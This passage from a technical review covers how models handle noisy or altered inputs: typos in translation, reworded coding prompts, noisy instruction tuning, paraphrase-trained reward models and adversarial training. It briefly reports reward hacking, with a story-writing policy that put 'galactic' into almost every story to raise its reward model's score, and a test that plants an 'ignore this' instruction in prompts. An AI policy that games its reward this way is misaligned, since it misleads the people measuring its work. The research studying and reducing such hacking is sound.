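Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German natural errors. About a third came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters. None of their artificial noise types removed a letter.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added synthetic noise of that kind and got much better results. They left 60% of the words clean and applied each of four errors to 10% of the words: a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a substituted letter or two swapped letters. They generated new noise each time a sentence appeared in training and used natural errors only for testing.

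On a test with as many natural errors as the collection allowed, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. The French score rose from 11.5 to 19.4 and the Czech score from 16.6 to 18.9. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point, falling for German and Czech and rising for French.

The German results for different mixtures show which kinds of noise mattered.

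| Noise in training | BLEU on natural errors |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Deletions only | 17.4 |
| Insertions only | 15.0 |
| Swaps only | 14.0 |
| Substitutions only | 12.0 |
| All four | 23.3 |
| All but deletions | 15.0 |
| All but insertions | 18.8 |
| All but substitutions | 20.2 |
| All but swaps | 23.1 |

The full mixture altered 40% of the words and each single noise only 10%, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from the larger amount of noise. But the four mixtures of three noises ranged from 15.0 to 23.1, depending on which noise was missing. Deletions mattered most, as expected if a third of real errors are missing letters. Mintun and colleagues found the same for images, where a few training examples similar to the test corruption produced most of the improvement.

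The same training did not consistently improve translation of Reddit posts. It lowered the score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and raised it from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts differ from standard text mainly in their slang, abbreviations and emoticons, which random typos do not resemble.

### Altered coding prompts

Most current language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and changing one letter can split a familiar word into several unrelated pieces. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that character changes therefore disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping whole words at the same rate of noise. The 18 language models they tested also differed more from each other under character noise than under dropped words, so a result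 on typos for one model is a weaker guide to other models than a result on dropped words.

Liu and colleagues tested character, word and sentence changes on six base configurations: CodeGen-2B, StarCoderBase-1B, StarCoderBase-3B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and CodeLlama-7B at two levels of numerical precision. They fine-tuned each on one unaltered dataset and 32 altered ones, producing 198 models. The unaltered dataset has 30,087 programming requests with answers, and the altered versions change only the wording of the requests.

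The character changes were typing errors, swapped letters and changes of case. The word changes were inserting a synonym, substituting a synonym and changing a word's ending. The sentence changes were translating the request into another language and back, putting it into the past tense and putting it into the future tense. Mixed training combined all nine methods.

They report a full matrix of results for StarCoderBase-1B on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The score is pass@1, the share of tasks where the model's top answer passes the tests. They altered every request in the four altered training sets.

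| Fine-tuned on (pass@1, %) | Clean | Character | Word | Sentence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unaltered prompts | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 14.5 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Mixed changes | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.7 |

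The right baseline for judging augmentation is the model fine-tuned on unaltered prompts. That fine-tuning alone raised the score on mixed changes from the base model's 3.0% to 17.9%, so comparing augmented models with the base model would overstate how much augmentation improves robustness.

Compared with that baseline, all four kinds of altered training lowered the score on clean prompts. Character training raised the score on character changes by 1.3 points but lowered it on the other altered tests by 2.3 to 3.4 points. Word training lowered the score by almost 2 points even on word changes, the kind used in training. Sentence training came closest to the baseline on clean prompts and slightly raised the score on character changes, although reward models provide better evidence that training on paraphrases helps with other changes.

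Mixed training scored best on character and word changes, but its only sizeable gain over the baseline was 2.3 points on character changes. It scored slightly below the baseline on the mixed test itself.

Most of these gaps are small. Liu and colleagues used 161 HumanEval tasks, so a one-point gap is less than two tasks, and the 2.3-point gain is fewer than four. A score near 20% has a standard error of about three points. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but a one-point gap is still too small to rank models reliably. The 4.2-point drop in clean accuracy from word training, about seven tasks, is somewhat more reliable.

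A second matrix separates the three character changes. Here again, training on a change did not always help with that change.

| Fine-tuned on (pass@1, %) | Clean | Typing errors | Swapped letters | Changes of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompts | 21.3 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Typing errors | 18.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Swapped letters | 18.6 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Changes of case | 19.6 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 16.3 |

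All three kinds of training helped with changes of case, the alteration that harmed the baseline model most. None helped with typing errors or swapped letters. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on changes of case generalises best. This is true among the three models trained on altered prompts, but the model trained on unaltered prompts did better than it on two of the three altered tests.

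### When relative degradation misleads

Relative degradation, the fraction of its own clean score that a model loses, gives a more favourable picture of the same models.

| Fine-tuned on (relative degradation, %) | Character | Word | Sentence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompts | 32.86 | 13.62 | 11.27 | 15.96 |
| Character changes | 12.85 | 15.08 | 7.26 | 18.99 |
| Word changes | 15.20 | 3.51 | 1.75 | 12.28 |
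| Sentence changes | 26.57 | 14.98 | 3.38 | 15.46 |
| Mixed changes | 17.82 | 8.42 | 4.95 | 12.38 |

The model trained on word changes degraded least on three of the four tests. When tested on word changes, it lost 3.51% of its clean score, while the model trained on unaltered prompts lost 13.62%. But it solved 16.5% of the word-altered tasks, and the other model solved 18.4%. A developer who expects users to reword their prompts would therefore get more working programs from the model trained on unaltered prompts, even though its score fell more.

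Word training had reduced the model's clean score to 17.1%, so even if altering the words had not lowered its score further, it would have solved fewer word-altered tasks than the baseline.

Whether sentence training looks better or worse than character and word training also depends on the measure. Across the six configurations, it was the only kind of altered training that did not significantly reduce relative degradation. But in the StarCoderBase-1B matrix, it scored higher than character or word training on clean prompts and on every altered test except character changes.

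The same problem affects the main comparison across models. Each cell in the table below shows two results, the first after fine-tuning on unaltered prompts and the second after mixed training.

| Model (%) | Clean pass@1 | Pass@1 on mixed changes | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 → 20.2 | 17.9 → 17.7 | 16.0 → 12.4 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3 → 24.3 | 23.6 → 23.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
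| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 → 14.2 | 14.3 → 14.7 | −3.6 → −3.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.4 → 33.0 | 25.4 → 29.3 | 28.3 → 11.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 37.9 → 37.5 | 31.3 → 33.0 | 17.4 → 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 51.5 → 50.0 | 45.2 → 42.4 | 12.2 → 15.2 |
| Average | 30.9 → 29.9 | 26.3 → 26.8 | 12.8 → 8.2 |

Average relative degradation fell by more than a third, but the average score on altered prompts rose by only half a point, or less than one task. Only the two CodeLlama configurations gained more than a point. StarCoderBase-1B counted as more robust even though it solved slightly fewer altered tasks. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, got worse on all three measures.

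Negative values also distort the average degradation. CodeGen-2B did slightly better on altered prompts than on clean ones, which lowers the average as if the model were more robust. Liu and colleagues treat a negative value as a weakness, since a robust model's score should not change in either direction. If the average used the size of each change regardless of sign, it would fall from 14.0% to 9.4%.

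Relative degradation can also be negative because a model has become worse on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk's French model trained on natural errors became worse at translating correctly spelt French. It scored 36.0 on natural errors and 28.8 on clean text, a relative degradation of −25%.

Very weak models can also look robust, because a model that can hardly do the task has little accuracy to lose. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports drops in percentage points rather than relative drops, and concentrates on the 28 of its 41 models with a clean accuracy above 30%. It found that the model with the highest clean accuracy, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

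For longer texts, a model can show more relative degradation than another even when its outputs change less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, trained a small model to summarise medical papers, using a penalty on the parts of a summary whose meaning changed most when the input changed. With typos in the input, the model's score for overlap with a reference summary changed by 32%, compared with 5% for a rival method. But only about 8% of the words in its summaries changed, compared with 68% for the rival method.

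Li and colleagues suggest that the lower overlap partly reflects valid rewording, but this is hard to reconcile with so few edits. A low score on clean text could also explain the pattern, because even a small absolute change would then be large in relative terms. Either way, ranking by the relative figure alone would have reversed the ranking by edits.

### How much of the data to alter

The matrices for coding prompts come from training sets in which every request was altered. Liu and colleagues also trained on mixtures in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the requests were altered. They drew three random samples at each share and compared the results with training on entirely unaltered and entirely altered data.

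The best balance between clean score and relative degradation came when 50% to 70% of the training prompts were altered. Altering less than 30% gave little protection. Raising the share from 0% to 100% lowered the clean score by less than five points.

Robustness did not increase steadily with the share of altered data. For CodeLlama-7B, relative degradation fell by 19.6 points when 70% of the data were altered, but by only 17.0 points when all of them were. CodeGen-2B's robustness hardly changed above 50%. Liu and colleagues write in one place that robustness keeps improving above 70% while accuracy suffers, and in another that robustness levels off there.

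The best share of altered requests is probably somewhere in the middle. At 10%, the training set has about 3,000 altered requests, or about 330 per method if the nine methods are equally represented. At 70%, it has about 2,300 per method. But each altered request replaces an unaltered one, so at 100% the model no longer trains on ordinary wording. Past some point, another synonym swap adds less than the unaltered request it replaces.

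This does not explain the smaller ups and downs. Liu and colleagues attribute them to random sampling, since some changes are more useful for training than others. The small test set is at least as likely a cause, because two or three tasks are enough to change the shape of the curve.

The researchers also varied the total amount of data, keeping the altered share at 60%. Doubling the data to about 60,000 requests reduced relative degradation by 25% to 35% for four of the six configurations, with little change in clean score. Tripling it did not improve most models further. The researchers suggest that the extra data dilute the informative changes, but the altered share was the same at every size. A simpler explanation is that the larger sets reused the same 30,087 requests, so they added new wordings but no new programming problems.

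### Noisy instructions that sometimes helped

In some experiments, altered prompts have improved clean performance. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion on about 123,000 general instructions. They altered none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them, dividing the altered ones evenly among six methods:

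- deleting common words such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter of the words with a language model's guesses
- inserting guessed words
- misspelling a quarter of the words

Several of these methods can change the meaning of a text. In one test question, the replacement method changed "correct" to "following", so the question no longer asked for the correct option. The altered tests used the same six methods, so they contained only kinds of change seen in training.

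The table compares models tuned on unaltered instructions with models tuned on half-altered ones. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The altered versions of MMLU and BBH have noise in every instruction.

| Model (accuracy, %) | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | BBH, original | BBH, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74.3 → 74.4 | 68.9 → 69.1 | 66.8 → 67.0 | 50.6 → 54.8 |
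| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.8 → 65.9 | 60.7 → 61.0 | 63.0 → 62.7 | 56.5 → 56.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 85.8 → 85.7 | 80.5 → 80.7 | 83.8 → 83.3 | 70.8 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 78.1 → 78.0 | 71.4 → 71.6 | 81.8 → 81.2 | 70.1 → 70.6 |

Most of these changes are tiny, but Qwen-2.5 7B gained 4.2 points on altered BBH. That model had scored 54.9% on the same test before any instruction tuning, so the noise mainly prevented a loss that tuning on clean instructions caused.

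Some larger gains on original tests appeared when all the instructions were altered. Llama-3.1 70B's score rose from 78.1% to 78.6% on the original MMLU and from 71.4% to 72.8% on the altered version. Llama-3.1 8B's score on the original BBH rose from 63.0% with no altered instructions to 66.2% with all of them altered. At the shares in between, in increasing order, it scored 66.0%, 62.7% and 62.9%, so the trend is no clearer than the one Liu and colleagues found.

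Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs that are much smaller than the differences in score between shares. On original MMLU the standard deviations are 0.0, which suggests that the runs repeated the test but not the training. If so, the standard deviations do not show how much the scores would vary with a new training run, and the 3.2-point gain for Llama-3.1 8B could be partly luck.

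Narrow alterations also gave mixed results on original tests. When Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1 8B on a smaller dataset, deleting common words raised its BBH score from 62.5% to 63.1%, while shuffling lowered it to 60.6%. On another dataset, shuffling every word of every instruction raised the score from 60.9% to 62.3%. The model scored 65.8% before tuning, so where noise helped, here too it reduced the harm from tuning rather than adding to the model's ability.

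A model can learn from an instruction with all its words shuffled because the rest of the prompt and the desired answer, which the noise did not change, often reveal the task. But in a coding request, the wording specifies what the program must do, which may be one reason Liu and colleagues usually found worse performance on clean prompts.

Worked examples in the test prompt may also affect whether tuning on altered data helps. With five examples before each MMLU question, Llama-3.1 8B scored 65.8% after tuning on clean data and 66.0% after tuning on fully altered data. Without examples, it scored 65.1% with clean data and 64.7% with altered data.

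*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also tests performance on clean data, comparing GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on clean data and on data with typos or grammatical errors in 20% to 40% of the examples. The tasks were judging sentiment, answering questions and translating. Of the 54 scores after noisy training, 28 were higher than the matching score from clean training and 26 were lower. Wrong labels did far more damage. Flipping 40% of them lowered Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment from 94.4% to 57.7%.

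The only consistent gain was for Qwen2 on question answering, where all six noisy versions beat clean training by 1.6 to 2.7 points. GPT-2 got slightly worse at translation with all six.

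## Reward models trained on paraphrases

Training reward models on paraphrases has made them more robust to many changes that are not paraphrases, which is one of the clearest cases of narrow augmentation improving robustness to held-out transformations. However, the training lowered clean accuracy and didn't help with every subject.

### What a reward model does

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it outputs a number $r(x, y)$, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers often train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. In the usual approach, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ is

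$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The developer then uses these scores to improve the responses of another language model, the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

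Both methods search for high scores, so they also find the reward model's mistakes. If a phrase raises the score without improving the response, training will make that phrase more common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model using only a reward model's score. The score kept rising, but the model's result on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Many developers now prefer rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests for code, but Baldo and colleagues argue that preference-based reward models are still valuable for open-ended tasks such as story writing.

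Sensitivity to the wording of a prompt can also lead to bad choices. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that score recordings of robots on how well the robots achieved a goal. When the researchers reworded the goal, GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in 15% to 30% of cases, depending on the kind of rewording. Across 11 models, those with more contradictory scores also picked worse recordings from sets of 20, with a correlation of 0.88. More capable models may both score more consistently and pick better recordings, so the correlation doesn't prove that the contradictions caused the bad choices.

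### The reWordBench test

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the examples in RewardBench, a standard test with 2,985 prompts. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and a reward model is right if it gives the better one a higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The 28 transformations fall into three groups:

- nine template changes, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding a random web link
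- ten changes that resemble natural variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back
- nine changes for code, mathematics or safety questions, such as shortening the variable names in a program

Some of these changes preserve the ranking of two responses but not their exact quality. Extra quotation marks arguably make a response worse, but they affect both equally, so the better one should still rank higher.

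Ten leading public reward models and GPT-4o all lost accuracy on the altered examples. In the mathematics questions, the final answer was always in a box in the better response and under an "Answer" heading in the worse one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so it had been using the format as evidence of quality. Among the seven models that output a score, the one that did best on the original test no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

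### Three ways of training

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models from the same starting model. Their data came from HelpSteer2, a set of conversations in which each response has ratings for quality, which can be treated as a single score $s$. Standard training minimises the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

For the other two models, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response, turning $y$ into $\tilde{y}$. Plain augmentation treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same score:

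$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde{y}) - s\big)^2$$

The third method instead penalises the model for scoring the two versions differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$ in the main experiments. This is consistency regularisation, as in AugMix, but applied to a score instead of class probabilities.

Suppose the correct score is 4. A model that gives both the original and the paraphrase a 3 has a loss of 2 under plain augmentation and 1 under the penalty. A model that gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 3 has a loss of 1 under plain augmentation and 10 under the penalty. Plain augmentation therefore favours the second model, which is more accurate but inconsistent, while the penalty strongly favours the first.

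Plain augmentation does discourage inconsistency a little. If $m$ is the average of the two scores and $d$ is the difference between them, its loss equals

$$2(m - s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$$

so the squared difference has a weight of one half, compared with 10 in the penalty.

### Results on held-out transformations

RewardBench has four categories. Chat covers ordinary conversations, Chat Hard has pairs with subtler differences, Safety tests whether the model prefers a refusal where one is appropriate, and Reasoning covers code and mathematics. Losses in the table are in percentage points.

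| Category and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Transformed accuracy (%) | Loss on paraphrases | Loss on other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat, augmentation | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| Chat, penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard, standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard, augmentation | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| Chat Hard, penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
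| Safety, standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Safety, augmentation | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Safety, penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning, standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning, augmentation | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning, penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

On Chat, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from transformations other than paraphrase from 15.9 points to 8.3, and plain augmentation cut it to 12.7. Some of the penalty's improvement came from lower clean accuracy, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but accuracy on transformed examples also rose, from 78.3% to 82.6%. Plain augmentation changed both less, raising accuracy on transformed examples by 2.5 points and lowering clean accuracy by 0.6.

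The penalty also raised transformed accuracy by 3.6 points on Chat Hard and 3.2 on Reasoning. Wu and colleagues highlight that it roughly halved the overall loss of accuracy on Chat Hard. But slightly more than half of that reduction came from the 4.2-point drop in clean accuracy.

On Safety, both methods reduced the accuracy lost to transformations, but only because accuracy fell more on the original inputs than on the transformed ones. Transformed accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.6% with augmentation and to 73.1% with the penalty. A developer who cares about safety questions would therefore do better with the standard model, whether or not the inputs are transformed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the lack of explicit safety examples in HelpSteer2, but they acknowledge that it has no explicit code or mathematics examples either, and both methods helped on Reasoning.

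Surprisingly, the penalty did not always help most on paraphrases, the only transformation used in training. On Chat Hard, it lowered accuracy on paraphrases from about 64% to 60% but raised accuracy on the other transformations from about 53.5% to 57.5%. These figures are approximate, calculated by subtracting each drop in accuracy from the clean accuracy. One possible reason is that rewording a response can erase the subtle difference that made it better or worse. The test also paraphrased the prompts, whereas the training data paraphrased only the responses.

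Results in the safety category followed the more familiar pattern. Training on paraphrases raised accuracy on paraphrases from about 73% to 77% but lowered it on other transformations from about 75.5% to 72.4%.

### Strengthening the penalty

Wu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and tested the models on a transformation very unlike a paraphrase. They copied the better response into the prompt, ahead of the real question, and added an instruction to ignore it.

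| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| Transformed accuracy (%) | 28.2 | 37.0 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 65.8 | 72.0 |

Without the penalty, the model did much worse than guessing, perhaps because the better response now looked like a repetition of the prompt. With the penalty at its usual strength of 10, accuracy was 38 points higher, though it was 3 points lower on clean examples.

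About 18 transformations other than paraphrase apply to Chat, so a gain of 38 points on one of them would raise the average by about two points, nearly half the improvement. We can't tell from the averages how evenly the rest of the improvement was spread. Wu and colleagues chose a strength of 10 as a compromise because the best strength differed between transformations. If they used reWordBench to choose it, the scores on held-out transformations are somewhat optimistic.

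### Choosing better responses

The penalty also seemed to help when the reward model was used to choose responses. Wu and colleagues had a policy write 64 responses to each prompt and took the one with the highest score. In another setting, they fine-tuned the policy on responses chosen this way. Two language models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, preferred the responses obtained with the penalty-trained reward model to those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons.

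Judges of this kind tend to favour longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52% with Llama as the judge, but 50%, 54% and 47% with Qwen. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs and has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points, so Qwen's judgements show no clear advantage. Qwen is also the more independent judge, because Llama wrote the training paraphrases.

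No people judged the responses. The comparison also left out the model with plain augmentation, so it can't show whether the extra paraphrases would have been enough without the penalty. Choosing among 64 responses is a milder search than long reinforcement learning, which has more opportunity to find a reward model's remaining mistakes.

### Why paraphrases may carry over

One likely reason is that paraphrasing changes different sentences in different ways. It can alter their words, word order, length and punctuation. In the linear model, each altered copy constrained only one combination of weights. A large set of paraphrases may supply many such constraints, whereas adding the same kind of comment to every program supplies few. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar shortage of constraints, in which limited preference data is not enough to distinguish the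 true reward from incorrect alternatives.

The penalty also directly measures the difference between the two versions' scores, so it falls only when those scores move closer together. Under plain augmentation, a model can lower its loss by predicting the ratings better on average, even if it still scores the two versions differently.

The experiment isolates only the effect of the penalty, because both altered models trained on the same paraphrases. The change in the training objective therefore explains why the loss on Chat fell from 12.7 points to 8.3, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's form from that of its weight of 10.

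The experiment does not test whether the variety of paraphrases matters. Testing this would require training another model with the same penalty on a narrower change, such as typing errors, and checking whether it also became more robust to other changes. Wu and colleagues left training on other transformations to future work.

### Stability training on images

A similar penalty had already broadened the protection from narrow training on images. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared it with plain augmentation. For a picture $x$, a distorted copy $x'$ and a label $\hat{y}$, stability training minimises

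$$L_0(x, \hat{y}) + \alpha D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary loss and $D$ measures how much the network's predictions differ. As in AugMix and the reward model, the label applies only to the original.

Laermann and colleagues first trained a small network, ResNet-18, on undistorted pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. They then continued training with one distortion, using either augmentation or the stability training penalty. After augmentation with thumbnail resizing, which shrinks a picture and enlarges it again, even the best network did nearly 10% worse on JPEG-compressed pictures than the baseline trained without distortions. Stability training with the same distortion caused no such drop.

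Stability training also carried over better than augmentation between related distortions. For every test in a group that included Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and resizing, stability training worked best when the model was trained on Gaussian noise. With augmentation, training on the test distortion itself always worked best. Augmentation could still do better than stability training at the exact strength of noise used in training, but it did worse at other strengths.

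The benefit did not extend from this group to geometric changes such as rotation. The reward model's protection seems to have extended further, from paraphrases to copied text with an instruction to ignore it. The reward models started from a pretrained language model, while the image networks started from random weights, and this difference may matter.

### CROME

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model what to ignore, but not what makes a response good. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to teach both with their method, CROME. A language model makes a response better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These edits are meant to change the correct ranking, so they are not semantic-preserving transformations.

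CROME also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question. Neither response answers it, so the pair counts as a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. Like the penalty on paraphrases, it pushes two scores together, but the two texts need not mean the same thing.

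In one experiment, Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the edits. The baselines were standard training and RRM, an earlier augmentation method that adds comparisons independent of the question.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Transformed accuracy (%) | Relative degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6 | 60.0 | 25.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 21.6 |
| CROME | 85.2 | 67.9 | 20.3 |

Unlike the penalty on paraphrases, CROME improved both clean and transformed accuracy. It beat RRM by 3.2 points on transformed examples, and about two of those points came from its higher clean accuracy. With Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the edits, clean accuracy reached 87.8%, and CROME did best on 21 of 23 transformations, none of which it had explicitly trained on. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench because it was not yet public, and they used different training data, so their scores are not directly comparable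 with those of Wu and colleagues.

Srivastava and colleagues object to paraphrases as training data because rewriting can accidentally change the quality of a response. They also doubt that paraphrases vary in the same ways as real responses. In their tests, however, adding paraphrases as ties worked better than using no ties.

The version of CROME that did best on transformed examples also relied on rewriting. It rewrote the worse response to match the content of the better one, kept the worse response's style, and labelled the pair a tie. This is close to paraphrasing the better response in another style, so the results support careful rewriting more than they count against it.

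CROME also chose better responses than the standard model in best-of-n tests judged by GPT-4. With four candidates per prompt, its choice won in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. With 32 candidates, it won in 45% and lost in 22%. The rest were ties, which became less common with more candidates, but CROME's win rate excluding ties was 67% in both tests.

### Later work

Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to score robot recordings and extended the penalty to the variance of its scores across several paraphrases of the same goal. The share of recordings with contradictory scores fell from 7.6% to 4.2% for synonyms and from 20.0% to 5.7% for the most extensive rewordings. Average error also fell, from about 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.4 on a five-point scale.

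The penalty probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. The baseline seems to be the model before any training on robot scores, and learning that task would itself reduce the error. RR-4B, a specialised reward model from other researchers, already gave contradictory scores for only 3.4% and 8.6% of recordings on the same two tests. The evaluation covered only paraphrases, so it provides no evidence about other transformations.

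Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to guide a search for responses that it scores wrongly, then fine-tune it on a small set of them. They report consistent gains in robustness on two preference datasets. The method needs no list of likely weaknesses, so it is more flexible than choosing a transformation in advance.

Correcting a reward model's known mistakes may still leave others for a policy to exploit. Baldo and colleagues used a language model to identify habits that their reward model overrated, such as beginning a counselling reply with "Okay". They retrained the reward model on these habits, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Policies did better when the researchers kept looking for new habits during training and penalised those as well.

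## Adversarial training against one or several kinds of perturbation

Some of the reward-model methods searched for the current model's mistakes and trained on them. Adversarial training makes that search part of every training step. It greatly improves robustness to the kind of perturbation used in training, but often lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Training against several kinds makes a model robust to more of them, but it is usually less robust to some of them than a model trained against that kind alone.

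### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. With the weights fixed, the training program searches $\Delta$ for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each example in a batch. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples and moves on to the next batch.

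Random augmentation replaces the maximum loss over perturbations with an average. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on each of nine rotations of a picture and 3 on a tenth. The average loss is 0.39 and the maximum is 3. Random augmentation uses nine steps in ten to train on rotations the network already handles, while adversarial training always uses the tenth rotation.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. They compared training on one random change per picture with training on the worst of ten, and in some runs they added a consistency penalty. In the worst-case test, a picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift. One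 of their datasets was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Training (clean / worst-case accuracy, %) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5 / 18.9 | 92.1 / 9.5 |
| One random change | 94.0 / 82.6 | 89.9 / 58.3 |
| Worst of ten | 96.0 / 90.4 | 91.8 / 71.2 |
| One random change, with penalty | 96.2 / 90.7 | 89.3 / 73.5 |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 96.1 / 92.7 | 90.4 / 77.5 |

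Training on the worst of ten beat random augmentation on both measures. But random augmentation with the penalty gave about the same worst-case accuracy as training on the worst of ten without it, and took less computation. Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its worst-case score on the test set, so the results with the penalty are slightly too high.

### Data that force a choice

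Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when networks were trained on small samples of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This might be expected if adversarial training picks the most useful altered copies. With more data the benefit disappeared, and adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

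They explain the loss with an example that has one reliable feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ other features equals $\eta y$ plus random noise with variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is hardly better than a coin toss. But the average of the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Together, the weak features therefore act as a second feature that predicts the label better than the first.

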